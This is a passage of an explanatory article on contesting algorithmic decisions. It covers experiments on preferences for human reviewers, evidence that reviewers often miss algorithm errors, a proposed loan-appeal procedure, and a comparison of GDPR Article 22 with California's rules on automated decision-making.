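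The researchers favour the explanation that students told bigger lies to the machine because people care what another person thinks of them. A human auditor may be more flexible than a program, but can also think less of a liar. If so, the students could really have believed in human discretion, but fear of being judged kept that belief from making them bolder. The evidence is thin, because only 17 students lied to the human under hidden rules and 22 to the machine, and the difference in the size of their lies was barely statistically significant.

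The students also couldn't speak to the auditor, so they couldn't try to influence the decision by explaining a false number or pleading for leniency. They could only hope that a human would overlook it. After reporting their numbers, they showed no significant preference for either kind of auditor. A student who has lied wants to avoid scrutiny, unlike a rejected applicant with a good explanation, who wants someone to look more closely than the algorithm did.

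## What the findings mean for appeal procedures

Lyons and colleagues found in 2023 that participants valued interaction with a reviewer, both to influence the reviewer and to be understood. A human who silently rereads the file offers little chance of either. As well as a human reviewer, an appeal procedure therefore needs a way for people to reach the reviewer, and the reviewer needs to be free to act on what they hear.

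People can have some control without a reviewer. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), writing in their university's magazine, suggested letting people check the information a system used, correct it and lodge disputes. They thought this might also reduce the number of appeals. If a bank's program has mistaken a loan applicant's sick pay for a permanent cut in salary, the applicant could fix the mistake without needing a review. But if the figures are right and the applicant wants somebody to consider why their income fell, correcting the data won't help.

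### When the human is the obstacle

An appeal procedure has to let people influence the human reviewer, as they expect to, and some people have good reason to doubt that it will.

Researchers at Harvard, Georgetown and elsewhere interviewed 44 people about refusals of housing assistance in the north-eastern United States and rural South India. They spoke to applicants, staff who ran the services, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. The researchers chose cases without algorithms to see how people already challenge human decisions. According to Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the study, applicants had trouble influencing officials, who had far more power. Applicants might not know how to speak convincingly to officials, and in India officials might ignore them.

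Applicants needed to know why the service had refused them, but an explanation was not enough for the many who were afraid to complain or lacked the legal knowledge to use it. Applicants did better with help from intermediaries, who made them feel safer about appealing, helped them build a case and pressed officials to respond. Charity workers in rural India went door to door offering this help, while many American applicants didn't know whom to call.

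The researchers chose marginalised communities, so these difficulties are probably worse than those of a typical bank customer. But more privileged people want help too, as Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each participant read a fictional letter from their city, which accused them of an illegal holiday rental and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. They had six weeks to object by telephone. The letter also disclosed that an AI system had helped to find them. (The researchers based it on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not put into use by January 2024.)

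Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought an AI system could not change its answer, while a human could deal with unclear cases. They also wanted a reviewer who would listen, and many wanted one who understood AI. A few described an appeal as a fight, and many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. All the participants had university degrees, so people with less education would probably need at least as much support.

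Every participant first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers gave them a list of factors that had raised their risk score, including the street code (3.87) and an anonymous report (2.5), but they could not tell from it what they had done wrong. One participant asked whether the city was accusing them of renting illegally or only reporting a probability that they had.

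Participants wanted the right to challenge the decision, but they resented having to use it. They agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One said that city employees should challenge the system's result before sending anyone a letter. This complicates the idea that people want control, since controlling an appeal also means doing the work.

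A hearing before the decision would avoid some of that work. In the American part of the housing study, applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before the service could refuse them because of a criminal record. People would probably also think an earlier hearing fairer, as the students in the 1990 work-goal experiment did.

Some rental interviewees thought they could challenge the AI system itself more effectively as a group. Several people who received similar letters might notice an error that each would mistake for bad luck if they appealed alone. Robodebt, for example, continued even after individuals won their appeals.

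### How well humans correct algorithms

An applicant who reaches a human reviewer still needs that reviewer to notice when the algorithm is wrong. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. Their final decisions were also less accurate than when people delegated the decision completely.

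Officials do not always catch a program's mistakes. Prison staff in Catalonia use a program to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and can confirm or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites figures showing that staff agree with the program 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend actually do. The high rate of agreement does not prove that staff are careless, because the program may still be right about most prisoners. But with so many false alarms, they are probably accepting a lot of mistakes.

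American bail judges often override an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A good human reviewer can therefore improve on an algorithm's decision, but applicants can't be sure of getting a good reviewer.

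Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Such rules therefore make flawed systems look safe, and let agencies and software companies blame the staff who were supposed to catch the errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

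A field experiment at a selective American university had a more encouraging result. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission about equally well but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, applicants would have been more likely to get in when the officers saw the higher one. On average, which score the officers saw made no meaningful difference to applicants' chances, even when the models disagreed substantially.

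This shows that human experts do not necessarily follow the score they see. It does not show that they decided well, since officers who ignored the scores and judged badly would have produced the same result. The university had also told officers to treat the score as a rough signal. A reviewer at a bank, by contrast, sees a refusal the bank has already issued and may feel pressure to defend it.

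None of these people were hearing appeals. Green explicitly addresses human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its result. An appeal comes later, and the person bringing it may supply a fact the algorithm never had, which should make an error easier to find. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on routine supervision than against relying on appeals. But Green's worry about a false sense of security applies to both, as Ofqual's reliance on appeals in 2020 shows.

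People's satisfaction with a procedure is also a poor guide to whether it works. Participants in the 2025 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues seemed to find human involvement fairer because it suggested ability and integrity. A bank could exploit this by advertising its reviewers' experience and integrity without overturning a single wrong refusal. Organisations would give people better information by publishing how often reviewers change decisions and having someone independent check a sample of the decisions they leave unchanged.

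### A reviewer whom people can persuade

The influence theory poses a problem for anyone designing an appeal. Applicants must be able to influence the reviewer, or nothing they say or send can get a mistake corrected. But the reviewer may also respond to confidence, education, the right accent or a threat to complain to a newspaper, in which case articulate people would win appeals that others with equally good cases would lose.

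Human discretion can increase unfairness or reduce it. In research that Lee and colleagues review, Kentucky judges overrode recommended bail conditions in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Yet child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced a racial disparity by using their own judgement. Black children were still more likely than white children to be selected for investigation, but the gap was 9% rather than the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

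One reply is that giving a reviewer new evidence is different from pressuring them. Evidence adds information about the case and should have the same effect whoever presents it, while pressure works through the reviewer's sympathies or fears and depends on who applies it. A hearing can let in both, but it also lets an applicant explain what a document means or learn that an important one is missing.

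Consider again the loan applicant whose income fell after an operation. A procedure could admit the evidence and limit the pressure as follows:

1. The bank sends the applicant the income figures it used and explains that the fall in income caused the refusal. The applicant can correct the figures and get help with the appeal.
2. The applicant sends a hospital letter and a letter from their employer confirming that they have returned to full pay.
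3. A loan officer who had no part in the refusal telephones the applicant. The officer asks the questions that the bank asks everyone in this situation, such as why the income fell and whether it has recovered.
4. The officer makes a fresh decision under a written rule. For example, a temporary fall in income might not count against someone who can show that its cause has ended.
5. The officer records which facts changed the decision, or why the new evidence was not enough.

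If the applicant mentions a second job during the call, the officer asks for a payslip and takes it into account, but the officer disregards any mention of a friendship with one of the bank's directors. An applicant who speaks hesitantly, or asks a friend to speak for them, should get the same answer as a confident speaker with the same letters.

The bank could test whether this happens by having another officer decide a sample of cases from the written record alone. If confident speakers did much better with the officer who had talked to them, the bank would have reason to suspect that their manner on the call, and not only their evidence, had influenced the decision. It would have to look at the cases to be sure, because some people explain relevant facts better aloud than on paper.

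Pressure would still influence decisions. The officer has to decide whether to believe applicants, and may find it easier to believe someone who resembles the officer. Asking for documents also disadvantages applicants who work for cash or whose employer refuses to write a letter. Intermediaries could help some of these applicants find other evidence, but the bank or a public body would have to pay for that.

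People might also like this kind of human reviewer less. The loan officer can still judge whether an explanation is convincing, unlike the rule-bound auditor in Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment. But people who hoped to charm a human reviewer would lose much of their reason for wanting one. They would still have process control, though the experiments so far don't show how many people would be satisfied with that.

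### The European and Californian rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita and colleagues say human intervention requires someone with the competence and authority to change the result.

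California's newer rules on automated decision-making technology are part of a package of privacy rules that began to apply on 1 January 2026, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, says this part takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand, explain the outcome, and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, as Min explains in *The ADM moment*. A business that chooses the appeal must provide a human reviewer with "the authority to overturn the decision", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)*, and the reviewer must consider the information the consumer submits.

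The table compares these two provisions with what people preferred in the experiments on loans and university admissions.

| Preference | GDPR, Article 22(3) | California's human appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human reviewer | Required | Required |
| A chance to take part | People can express their point of view | The reviewer must consider what people submit |
| Speaking to the reviewer | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
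| A fresh decision | Not specifically required | Not specifically required, but the reviewer must be able to change the decision |

California's wording is more useful to someone who wants to influence the decision, because a right to express a view does little if the reviewer can ignore it. Neither provision guarantees the conversation that people valued in the experiments. People also preferred cheap reviews. Requesting a review under the GDPR is generally free, but an applicant may still spend days collecting letters or need to pay for advice.

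A Californian business can also avoid offering the appeal by offering the opt-out. Wang and colleagues describe an opt-out as a form of exit and an appeal as a form of voice. Job seekers in their experiment valued the two fairly similarly, but an opt-out mostly helps people who distrust the program before it makes a decision. Someone who expected the program to approve their loan may realize only after a refusal that they want to argue their case to a person.

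Both provisions let the organisation review its own decision. Margot Kaminski, a law professor quoted in Pursuit, has asked whether a company can provide a fair process when its interests differ from those of its users. An independent reviewer would be closer to the third party that many people in the rental interviews wanted. Such a reviewer would also be closer to a new decision-maker, whom people consider fairer than the original one.

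The most serious gap is in the range of decisions the rules cover. Article 22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means, an approach Green found in 20 of the 41 policies. California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of replies to public comments. The California rules also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, so they would not apply to a government system like robodebt.

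An organisation can therefore escape these duties by involving a human in the first decision. *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that in California this person must know how to interpret the program's output and have the authority to change the decision. But people can have this knowledge and authority and still almost always agree with the program, as the Catalan prison staff do.

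Many applicants would probably welcome the change, since the job seekers valued a human decision-maker more than a human appeal. But they would give up the right to challenge the decision in return for a person who might usually accept the program's recommendation.
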